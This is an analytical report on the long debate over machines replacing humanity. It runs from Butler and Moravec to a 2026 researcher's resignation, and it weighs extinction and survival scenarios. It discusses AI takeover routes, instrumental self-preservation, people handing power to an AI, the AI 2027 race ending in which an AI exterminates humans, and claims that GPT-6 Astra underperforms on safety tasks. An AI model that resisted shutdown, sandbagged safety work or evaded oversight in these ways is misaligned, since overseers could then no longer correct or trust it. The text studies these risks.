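# Machines replacing humanity: the outcomes people debate and how to assess a risk whose outcomes are unknown

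## What replacement by machines means and where the fear comes from

Since the mid-nineteenth century, writers have debated the prospect of machines replacing humanity. Broadly, this means that machines take over human work or decisions, or take the place of human beings themselves. The people who fear it, and the smaller number who welcome it, imagine very different outcomes. In some, everyone dies, and in others, people live on with no lasting influence over the world, merge with their machines, or stay behind while machines spread through space. The recurring questions are what would become of human beings once they had built something more capable than themselves, and how to weigh such a danger while its outcome is unknown.

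Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, such as holding a conversation or writing a program. Developers train most of today's leading systems on large amounts of data instead of writing rules for their behaviour, so even the developers cannot tell what a system will do just by inspecting it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including strategy and scientific research. Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend.

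An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In this report, human extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain, whether or not anything succeeds them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) emphasizes permanence in *The Future of Humanity*. A pandemic that killed 95% of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe in his sense if the survivors could rebuild.

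### Butler, Moravec and Joy

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory of evolution to machines less than four years after Darwin published it. Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote it as a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, which printed it on 13 June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". He treats machines as a new kingdom of life with the lever as its common ancestor. His argument doesn't require machines to have desires, because people keep the designs that serve them and drop the rest, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He gives an example of a vestigial organ, the small bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad foot for the pipe to stand on. Engineers also keep adding to the "self-regulating, self-acting power" of machines, which he expects to become for them what intellect has been for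 humans. He concludes that, in the course of ages, humans will find themselves the inferior race.

Butler then describes a surprisingly comfortable future, in which humans will stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans, and will probably live better than they do in their present wild state. He bases this on mutual dependence. Machines need people to feed them, repair them and above all build them, so the end of mankind would leave the machines as badly off as the end of farm animals would leave the British. This holds only until machines can reproduce without help, and he notes that machinery already takes part in making machinery. But he then demands the immediate destruction of every machine. If readers object that this is impossible, he adds, that proves their servitude has begun.

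The letter is partly a spoof and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that Butler later put its argument into his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the "Book of the Machines". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports that at least three writers in the two decades after 1860 wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve, and about what they might mean for humankind.

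Butler's machines improve only because people select them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines could come to improve without people. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century, but none did. Bostrom, who quotes the argument, points out a gap in it. The easiest improvements come first, so the feedback becomes explosive only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

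Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned these ideas into a forecast with dates in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated from the nerve cells of the retina that a computer would need about ten trillion operations a second to match a human brain. He then extended the falling price of computing and concluded that a supercomputer would reach that speed by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. Graphics cards for home computers passed that speed years before 2030, but whether a brain needs that speed is still a guess. Moravec also argued that such machines would manage their own design and manufacture, and that human culture could then continue without human bodies. The book is also a source of the thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a brain with a simulation bit by bit. Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's children and was content for them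 to take its place. In a 1989 article he called himself an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of the idea of human extinction, quotes this line in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*.

Moravec's later book *Robot* describes how machines could displace humans without violence. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people. They would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive prices beyond what humans could afford. He allowed that governments might delay this for a long while by taxing the robots to support the humans. That concession is significant because humans,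 unlike marsupials, have property and governments, and people who own the robot industries grow richer as those industries grow. Moravec's argument works only if humans will lose both, and the displacement of the marsupials is not evidence that they will.

Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in *Wired*, brought the *Robot* passage to a wide readership. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which made him an unlikely person to call for a halt. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could all copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but one robot can become many. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large installations, while the new technologies might require only knowledge. Companies were developing them for profit, with no war to justify the hurry.

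Joy also reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. The passage had disturbed Joy before he learned who wrote it. Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people, and describes two possible outcomes. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions become too complex for anyone to take over again and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines, no longer needs anyone's labour, and may kill the rest of humanity, let it dwindle, or keep it as something like a pet. Joy called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning.

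Joy considered several ways out and rejected them. He thought defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. Flight into space by self-copying probes would abandon most people, and the danger might follow the rest. Moving human minds into robots would probably not preserve anything human. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies, and cited the treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) as examples. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with large commercial uses. He also thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years. That breakthrough did not come, though his worry about robotics has held up better.

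### The alarm of September 2026

For nearly all of this history, the machines in question did not exist. By late 2026, AI systems write and repair software, do original mathematics, and work through long tasks as agents, choosing the intermediate steps themselves. Superintelligence remains a forecast, since no public system yet far exceeds people at practically every intellectual task, but the gap has narrowed enough to change how people discuss it. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, names OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, among the events that made people outside the industry pay attention. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report concern that misaligned behaviour had become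 harder to detect in it.

In the second week of that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and explained why in a post on X. He had worked at both companies and wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that the companies' safety work cannot keep up with the pressure on it, though he did not call it a sham. He also said that researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The post had 159 million views within days, according to Casey Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*.

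This resignation differed from an ordinary grievance because people still at the company agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who also works there, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, according to Fortune (2026).

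Other researchers had quit with similar warnings and far less effect, and observers disagree about why this one spread. A follow-up article in Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to politics. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and there was no public backlash for his warning to join. By the spring of 2026, three pollsters had found majorities of Americans opposed to new data centers. Lambert gives more weight to the technology's rising stakes and to the fact that "fear sells". Both explanations could be true, but neither shows whether the fear is justified. Nor does the common suspicion that AI companies issue warnings as marketing or to shape regulation in their favour. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, grants that this suspicion may be right but thinks people should take the warnings seriously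 anyway.

Polls from that autumn give a more mixed picture than the headlines did. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from the end of September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though people can be somewhat concerned about this without expecting it to happen. A smaller share, 53%, expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and that figure had barely moved since March. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. According to CBS News' *Will AI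 harm humans?*, most Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

### Work, power, population and descent

A person who tells a pollster that machines may replace us could mean any of four things.

Machines replace humans at work when they do the tasks that people used to do, and in power when they make the decisions that determine how the world runs. People who are alive but have lost lasting influence in this way are disempowered. If they gave the decisions away on purpose, the change was a handover. Machines replace humans as a living population when they occupy the Earth, or wherever most activity then takes place, and biological humans are gone. They replace humans as a line of descent when the inhabitants of the future do not come from humans, either by birth or by the copying of human minds.

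One kind of replacement can happen without the others. A power loom replaces weavers only at work. Butler's domesticated humans have lost all power but have more work than ever, because they must tend the machines. In Kaczynski's version, machines take over the work first, then gain power because people cannot do without them. If every person on Earth became software, the biological population would be gone, but humanity's line of descent might well continue. Moravec defined descent most broadly, counting any machine that inherits human culture as a child of humanity. Under that definition, humans cannot lose their line of descent to their own machines, whatever the machines are like. Whether some AIs could count as "us" is a serious question that a definition should not settle in advance.

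Much of the argument about replacement is about how one of these four events might lead to another. Lost work is supposed to lead to lost power through dependence, and to a vanished population through rising prices. Each proposed link is a claim about economics, politics or the behaviour of machines and needs its own evidence, so even certainty that AI will take most jobs is not by itself a reason to expect extinction.

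### Extinction with heirs and without

Bostrom separates two ways for the human species to end. It may die out and leave no meaningful continuation, or it may change so much that its members no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres calls the permanent disappearance of the species "terminal" extinction, and calls it "final" if there are also no successors. Extinction is "normative" if successors exist but lack something that we regard as essential. The standard example is a civilisation of machines that build, calculate and expand, and might look like thriving successors to an outside observer, but have no conscious experience.

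The word "humanity" has two meanings in this literature. Most people use it to mean the species. Many transhumanists, who want to improve human beings radically through technology, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, also include the species' posthuman descendants. Under this wider meaning, *Homo sapiens* could vanish without "human extinction" if its posthuman descendants survived. Torres, in Truthdig, calls this a "sneaky" redefinition that lets people campaign against extinction while working towards the end of the species. One example is Elon Musk, who describes himself as a humanist opposed to "extinctionists" and owns Neuralink, a company that aims to join human brains to AI.

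Torres is right that the two meanings cause confusion, but the charge of concealment is weaker, because Bostrom openly defines an existential disaster as one that annihilates "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtails its potential for desirable development. That wording allows for heirs who are not human. Torres is also too quick to equate merging with extinction. The *Truthdig* essay calls merging brains with AI extinctionism "in an obvious and undeniable sense", arguing that posthumans would marginalise or eliminate everyone else. They might, but people with and without implants could also live alongside each other, and ruling that out requires an argument.

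### Eight combinations

Extinction, cyborgisation (joining human bodies or brains with machines) and expansion into space could all happen in the same future, though they are often presented as if one had to pick the likeliest. Extinction concerns who is still alive, cyborgisation concerns what kind of body or brain people have, and expansion concerns where machines go. For example, people could upload themselves, the last biological humans could die, and the uploads could then leave for other stars. It is also possible that none of the three happens and life continues much as it is now.

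Three yes-or-no questions separate the outcomes more clearly, and their answers can combine in eight ways. The first is whether biological humans survive. The second is whether altered or uploaded humans exist, meaning people changed beyond the present human range, or software that reproduces a particular person's mind. The third is whether machines spread beyond Earth, as settlements or probes that sustain and copy themselves, which the Voyager spacecraft cannot do.

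Two well-known lists of futures fit into this scheme. Bostrom groups futures into four families: extinction; recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers; plateau, in which technology stops advancing not far above today's level; and posthumanity. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), describes twelve scenarios for the time after superintelligence becomes possible, and the table uses ten of them. Tegmark does not always say whether machines leave Earth, so some placements in the table are a matter of judgement.

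| Biological humans survive? | Altered or uploaded humans exist? | Machines spread beyond Earth? | Bostrom's family | Tegmark's scenarios | Who could hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Posthumanity | Libertarian utopia | Any group, or each in its own territory |
| Yes | Yes | No | Posthumanity | Egalitarian utopia | Humans and altered humans jointly, one of them alone, or AI |
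| Yes | No | Yes | Posthumanity, if life has changed radically enough | Enslaved god; benevolent dictator; zookeeper | Humans in the first scenario, AI in the other two |
| Yes | No | No | Plateau; recurrent collapse | 1984; reversion | Humans, many or few |
| No | Yes | Yes | Posthumanity, and extinction by transformation | None | Altered or uploaded humans, or AI |
| No | Yes | No | Posthumanity, and extinction by transformation | None | Altered or uploaded humans, or AI |
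| No | No | Yes | Extinction of the species, though machines continue | Conquerors; descendants | Machines |
| No | No | No | Extinction by dying out | Self-destruction | Nobody, or machines that stay on Earth |

In Tegmark's libertarian utopia, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligent machines live in peace under property rights. In his egalitarian utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace after abolishing property. The enslaved god is a superintelligence that people confine and use to produce wealth. The benevolent dictator is an AI that runs society under strict rules that most people accept, and the zookeeper is an AI that keeps some humans around like zoo animals. "1984" is a human surveillance state that permanently blocks superintelligence, and "reversion" is a return to simple technology like that of the Amish. The conquerors are AIs that get rid of humanity. The descendants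 are AIs that also replace humanity, but gently, so that the last humans see them as worthy offspring, which is close to what Moravec hoped for. In self-destruction, humanity kills itself some other way before any superintelligence exists.

The last column adds a fourth question, who holds power, because most people care a great deal about the answer and the other three questions don't cover it. The enslaved god and zookeeper scenarios share a row. Biological humans survive in both, and machines may be active across the solar system in both, but humans give the orders in the first, while machines keep humans in captivity in the second. Power can lie with all humans, a few of them, altered humans, machines, or some mixture, so the fourth question can't be answered with yes or no.

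Bostrom's families also overlap. If everyone changes into something else, the result is both posthumanity and extinction, and he acknowledges this by postponing "transformation scenarios" from his discussion of extinction to his discussion of posthumanity. His posthuman condition does not require altered bodies. A radical enough change in how people live, such as in lifespan or population size, is sufficient, so posthumanity can appear in a row where every human is still biologically ordinary.

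His argument about the middle two families does not depend on any particular technology. Recurrent collapse needs a cause that is strong enough to bring civilisation down every time but never strong enough to wipe out humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that each cycle has a 5% chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to posthumanity. The chance that the pattern lasts through fifty cycles is then 0.95^50, or about 8%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero with further cycles. The pattern could last for ever only if the chance of either ending fell fast enough from one cycle to the next.

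A permanent plateau faces a similar difficulty. Bostrom argues that humanity could stop there by choice only if the unwillingness to go further became strong enough to halt research, bound every country and every underground laboratory, and lasted for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to work without tools such as worldwide surveillance or mind control that would themselves transform the human condition. Joy's relinquishment would have to meet these conditions to be a permanent answer, and Tegmark's "1984" probably fails the last one. The argument is sound, but it concerns the very long run. It gives no reason to think that our present condition will end in this century rather than in ten thousand years. A fifty-year pause would also demand much less than a permanent one.

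### A reserve and an upload

A single outcome can be classified differently under different definitions. Suppose that machines run the world and keep five hundred humans in a pleasant reserve. *Homo sapiens* is not extinct, so the answer to the first question in the table is "yes", just as it would be for eight billion free people. The humans are disempowered, since their decisions affect nothing outside the reserve. If the arrangement is permanent, it is also an existential catastrophe in the sense used here, because humanity has lost nearly all its prospects. It might not be one under Bostrom's wording, because if the machines were conscious and flourishing, the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life" might be entirely intact.

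A "yes" to the first question could also stop being true. Butler expected machines to treat humans kindly because they could not reproduce without human help, and by his own account that protection would end once they could. His comparison with horses is less reassuring now than it was in 1863, because most horses in industrial countries disappeared after engines took over their work, though people still treat many of the remaining ones well. A reserve for humans would last only as long as its keepers had some reason to maintain it, and Torres, in Truthdig, thinks such "legacy humans" would more likely vanish. An answer to the first question therefore needs to state what period it covers and what would keep it true.

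Suppose instead that everyone has uploaded. Bostrom describes uploading as preserving a brain in a glass-like state, slicing it, scanning the slices with microscopes, reconstructing the network of neurons from the images, and running that network on a powerful computer. If it works, the software has the memory and personality of the original. Once the last person has uploaded, no members of *Homo sapiens* are alive, so this is human extinction, although humanity in the wider sense has not ended. Whether it is what Torres calls normative extinction depends on whether the uploads are conscious, and whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on both that and the kind of future they have.

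The table puts the case in one of two rows, both with no biological humans and many uploaded ones, depending on whether there is expansion into space. People can agree on the row and still disagree about whether anyone survived, because the procedure destroys the brain it copies. If a faithful copy is the same person, everyone survived. Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, "or even human". If he was right, everyone on Earth has died and left behind software with their memories.

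## Extinction: the argument that no humans would be left

The most drastic outcome is that no humans are alive anywhere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this will follow if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California that has warned of the danger for about twenty years. The book's title skips several steps, and the argument is easier to test with all of them written out:

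1. Someone builds AI that is able to overpower humanity.
2. The AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend.
3. It can pursue those aims better if humans are not in charge.
4. It tries to take control and succeeds.
5. Humans then die, either because the AI kills them on purpose or because machines use the land, energy and materials that people need.
6. No group of people survives and recovers.

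Each premise depends on the earlier ones. Public debate tends to focus on whether AI could take over the world, but it could do so and leave humans alive.

A common objection to arguments like this one is that they depend on too many uncertain premises. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, who accuses people worried about AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic partly supports this objection. If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. That is a good reason not to be certain of extinction, but a 26% chance would still be alarming.

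In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the argument to two claims, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then reverse the question by asking what would have to happen for humanity to survive, so an optimist has to pick a "survival story" and defend it. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a reply to the paper, welcomes this reversal. But the reversal puts optimists at a disadvantage, because whichever side has to tell the detailed story will look speculative. *AI Survival Stories* also uses "destroy" broadly, to cover near-extinction and the loss of personal autonomy, so someone who finds every survival story implausible need not expect extinction.

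| Survival story | What happens | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | That anyone builds AI able to overpower humanity |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | That anyone builds AI able to overpower humanity |
| Alignment | Destroying humanity would not promote the AI's aims | That the AI has unintended aims, or that human control obstructs them |
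| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | That the AI succeeds in taking control |
| Wildlife refuge | AI rules the Earth but leaves people somewhere to live | That humans then die |
| Escape | Some people move out of the AI's reach | That no group survives |

The paper files the refuge and the escape under alignment. They deserve separate rows because both allow a takeover.

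### Building AI that could overpower humanity

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's online introduction to its views, argues that nothing stops AI progress at the human level. Its best example is Go, where AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. But Go is a closed system with fixed rules, so progress in other abilities may not follow the same pattern.

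Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued about this in the autumn of 2026. Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he called most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous". One of his objections is that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

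Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only common sense to argue that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason for it to do so just short of human intelligence. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. Studies of rats, primates and birds find a general factor behind their performance on different tests, and the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training.

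Events have favoured Alexander over Pinker, who doubted in 2023 that these systems would improve exponentially. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But Pinker's remark about experiments still holds, because mathematics is the field where a machine needs them least. To overpower humanity, AI would also need knowledge of how factories, armies and crowds behave, and it could get some of this only by experiment. That could delay the danger a good deal without removing it.

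The premise also doesn't require superintelligence. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue that AI could threaten human existence without having human-level general intelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe one way this might happen, in which millions of AIs no smarter than people control much of the economy and weaponry.

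A ban could still prevent the premise from coming true. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to it: governments don't agree that the danger exists, the technology is lucrative, and anyone who stops alone falls behind. They think a frightening accident might convince governments of the danger and help them agree on a ban, as disasters turned the public against airships and nuclear power. But the profits would still tempt them. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that no such backlash has held back a technology for a thousand years, though few people would judge a ban by that standard in its first decades.

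### Aims that nobody intended

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the resulting AI may have aims its developers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception and drink zero-calorie soda. The comparison shows that selecting for one thing can yield a creature that pursues another. It is less helpful as a forecast, because AI developers inspect their systems and correct them with a goal in view, and evolution involves no such process.

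But their tools for correction are crude. In the method that Cappelen and colleagues single out, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This rewards answers that look good to the person judging them. The same paper cites a list, kept at Google DeepMind, of almost a hundred cases in which AI did something other than what its designers wanted. In one well-known failure of this kind, a program that was supposed to win a boat race drove in circles instead, hitting the same targets for points.

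Evidence from 2026 concerns far more capable systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If the model is holding back, this is troubling, because AI companies hope that AI will do much of the work of making future systems safe. But a poor score alone can't show that it is holding back. The tasks may be harder than others, or training may have made the model overcautious about the subject. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need tasks of equal difficulty that differ only in whether they concern safety, along with evidence that the model can do the work under other conditions. Even proof of holding back would establish unwanted conduct on only one type of task, while the extinction argument requires an aim that persists across situations and that the AI would pursue for years.

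Cappelen and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Alexander Pan and others as a sign of power-seeking. Pan's team put AI agents into text adventure games and recorded how the agents treated other characters while pursuing their goals. Humans wrote those games, and power often helps a player win them, so the experiment shows that AI can learn to seek power where power is useful, but not that it will do so everywhere.

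### Why human control would get in the way

Whatever its goal, an AI will probably achieve more if it keeps running and has more resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals converge on the same means. Human control threatens both means, because people may switch the AI off, retrain it or give its computers to another project.

In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) discusses with Pinker whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Pinker has long held that the two are separate. He is right, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a desire for power. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, accepts that machines lack human drives but adds that an AI that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could still develop a tendency to preserve itself, much as living things do without wishing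 to. Butler made the same argument, except that here the AI does the selecting.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that not every capable AI must seek power, and that whether power is useful depends on the system and its constraints. A program whose goal is to finish a translation by noon gains little from power, while one whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible gains a great deal, since it could use more computers to prove more theorems.

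Cappelen and colleagues note that humanity could survive if AI were merely indifferent to people, without being benevolent. Such an AI might care only about obscure mathematics, or fly off into space and leave humanity alone. They doubt that this would last, partly for a commercial reason. If an AI left the Earth without harming anyone, its developers would treat it as a failed product and keep building until they had one that stayed and was useful.

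### Taking control

An AI that is brilliant at mathematics may have no influence outside its chat window. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, its influence also depends on how far it can act without approval, which tools and systems it can reach, how long it can keep operating, and how well it can plan against opposition. They express the problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can bring about at time t and C_control(t) is people's ability to understand, restrict and interrupt them. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so the formula can't yield a number. The formula does help reveal the common mistake of judging the danger only by whether the gap is growing. The remaining safeguards may still be adequate when AI improves faster than control and the gap widens, while a gap that isn't growing may already be too wide.

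In the best-known story of a takeover, people hand over control voluntarily. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues narrate the arrival of superhuman AI in detail, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They wrote two endings, "slowdown" and "race". In the race ending, the leading American company sees signs that its AI is misaligned but carries on because a Chinese competitor is close behind. The AI behaves well, and people let it run more and more of the economy and the armed forces. Diseases and poverty largely disappear before the AI turns on people.

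"AI 2027" calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. Its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people across the board, but their median dates were later. The scenario is useful mainly for showing that a takeover need not start with a battle. It can't establish how likely such a takeover is, because a story with many details is less probable than any one of those details.

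Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Pinker is about whether people would really give so much away. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange, Pinker sees the machines' reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power. Alexander seems right about people's willingness, because an AI that keeps making money and curing diseases is hard to refuse, and each transfer may look sensible on its own.

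People could also keep the power to intervene and use it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that for oversight to save humanity, it would have to work for thousands of years against ever more capable systems, although even the best safety tools depend on bottlenecks that can fail. As long as nothing went wrong, developers would have a reason to build something more dangerous. A critic suggested that people might deter hostile AI much as states deter each other. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can deter a vastly more powerful opponent. They have a point, but much of the difficulty comes from requiring oversight to last thousands of years. Oversight that worked for fifty years might give people time to solve the alignment problem.

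### From losing control to dying

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that if all this happened and AI ruled the Earth, extinction still wouldn't necessarily follow. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years and expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. He writes that even if the machines had a motive and nobody could unplug them, one would still have to explain how they would kill every human. He has never seen anyone do this well. He considers the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt, and valuable as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. The online *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* calls this sort of objector a "How-skeptic".

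Marcus also complains that talk of doom has made the AI companies richer, and Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie worry in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that such talk distracts from harm that AI does now. These are reasons to talk less about extinction, but they aren't evidence about whether it will happen.

One possible answer to Marcus is that the AI would kill people on purpose because they were in its way. In the race ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment" and exterminates them in 2030. Pinker (2026) quotes this passage with evident disbelief at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his long reply to Alexander.

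The ending is less absurd than he makes it sound, but it gives the AI a weak motive for killing everyone. An AI that already controls the world can build around people or move them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a better motive: humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which would be a serious rival. That would give the first AI good reason to take away people's chip factories and large computers. It would need to kill people only if that was easier than watching them, which it might be for an AI with no concern for them at all.

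The other answer is that nobody has to intend the deaths. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* quotes the standard line that humans "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The usual illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including us, into paperclips. Pinker singles out this scenario as preposterous, and it is weak as a claim about human bodies. All living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, much less than the iron ore mined in a year, so a machine in search of raw material would have little reason to start with us.

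People need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and an expanding machine economy might leave them none of these. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise heat, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If machines doubled that rate every year, with power from a source such as nuclear fusion, then after six years the waste heat would warm the Earth about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. After eleven years it would equal about a third of the sunlight that the planet absorbs, and hardly anything could live on the surface.

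This argument is stronger than the one about atoms because it doesn't require machines to be hostile, and the harm it describes would reach everyone. But it assumes that machines would keep expanding on Earth when they could expand elsewhere, and that they wouldn't care how this affected Earth's inhabitants.

### The price of sparing humanity

A superintelligence that could build in space might leave people the whole Earth and its sunlight and lose almost nothing, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about the refuge. Once people can no longer threaten the AI, they hinder it only by using resources, and it may not insist on using all of those itself.

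In 2024, Yudkowsky responded to the argument that an AI could spare the sunlight that reaches Earth because it is a tiny share of the Sun's output. He compared the AI to a man with 170 billion dollars, who will not give a stranger 77 dollars merely because it is a similarly tiny share of his fortune. People give up even a small amount only for something they want at least a little, and an AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to leave them the sunlight.

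The dispute is about whether an AI with unintended aims would care about people slightly or not at all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that slight concern is quite plausible because AI learns from human writing, which is full of concern for others. People spend small sums to protect animals that are of no use to them. But they have also wiped out many species that they could have saved for little money, usually because nobody who could have prevented it was paying attention.

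An AI that cared slightly about humans might not keep us alive either, since creatures that only resemble us could satisfy its concern. In the race ending, the AI has bred creatures from humans that are as different from us as corgis are from wolves, and they sit in offices and approve of whatever it does. An AI that wanted human approval could get it more reliably from such creatures than from us.

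An AI would have least to lose by sparing people once it had spread beyond the Earth and had nothing to fear from them. It would have most to lose just after a takeover, when it would still share one planet with eight billion people who might fight back or build a rival, but that is also when it would need them most.

### How long machines would need people

Pinker's insurance is a modern version of the dependence on humans that Butler expected to keep people safe. Today's AI runs on chips from a few extremely complicated factories, which depend on suppliers in many countries. People also mine the metals and repair the power lines. An AI that killed everyone under these conditions would soon stop running. An AI that understood this and aimed to keep running would have to wait until robots could do all this work, including making more robots.

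Machines' dependence on human labour is a good argument against sudden extinction in the near future, such as stories in which a program escapes from a laboratory and kills everyone within days. The argument is weaker over a longer period, because human labour is expensive and companies are trying to build machines that can run the whole chain of production. In the race ending, people help to build the robot economy that later makes them unnecessary. Even machines that still depended on human labour might need only a few million workers in the right places, so this dependence would not protect everybody.

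Even the near-term protection assumes that the AI is competent enough to judge how much it relies on people. An AI that misjudged this could destroy them and then itself, leaving no humans and eventually no machines, as in the last row of the earlier table.

### Survivors in remote places

People leave the final premise unargued more often than any other. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that severe disruption, the collapse of civilisation and extinction each need their own argument. A failure of the world's banks and communications would be terrible, but states could recover from it. Even if they didn't, and industry and government disappeared for centuries, farmers and herders might survive. People live scattered over every continent, some depend very little on modern infrastructure, and many would adapt. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill these people too.

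Their notation shows where the missing argument belongs. Let C be a catastrophe that AI causes on the scale of a whole civilisation, and E a permanent loss such as extinction. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

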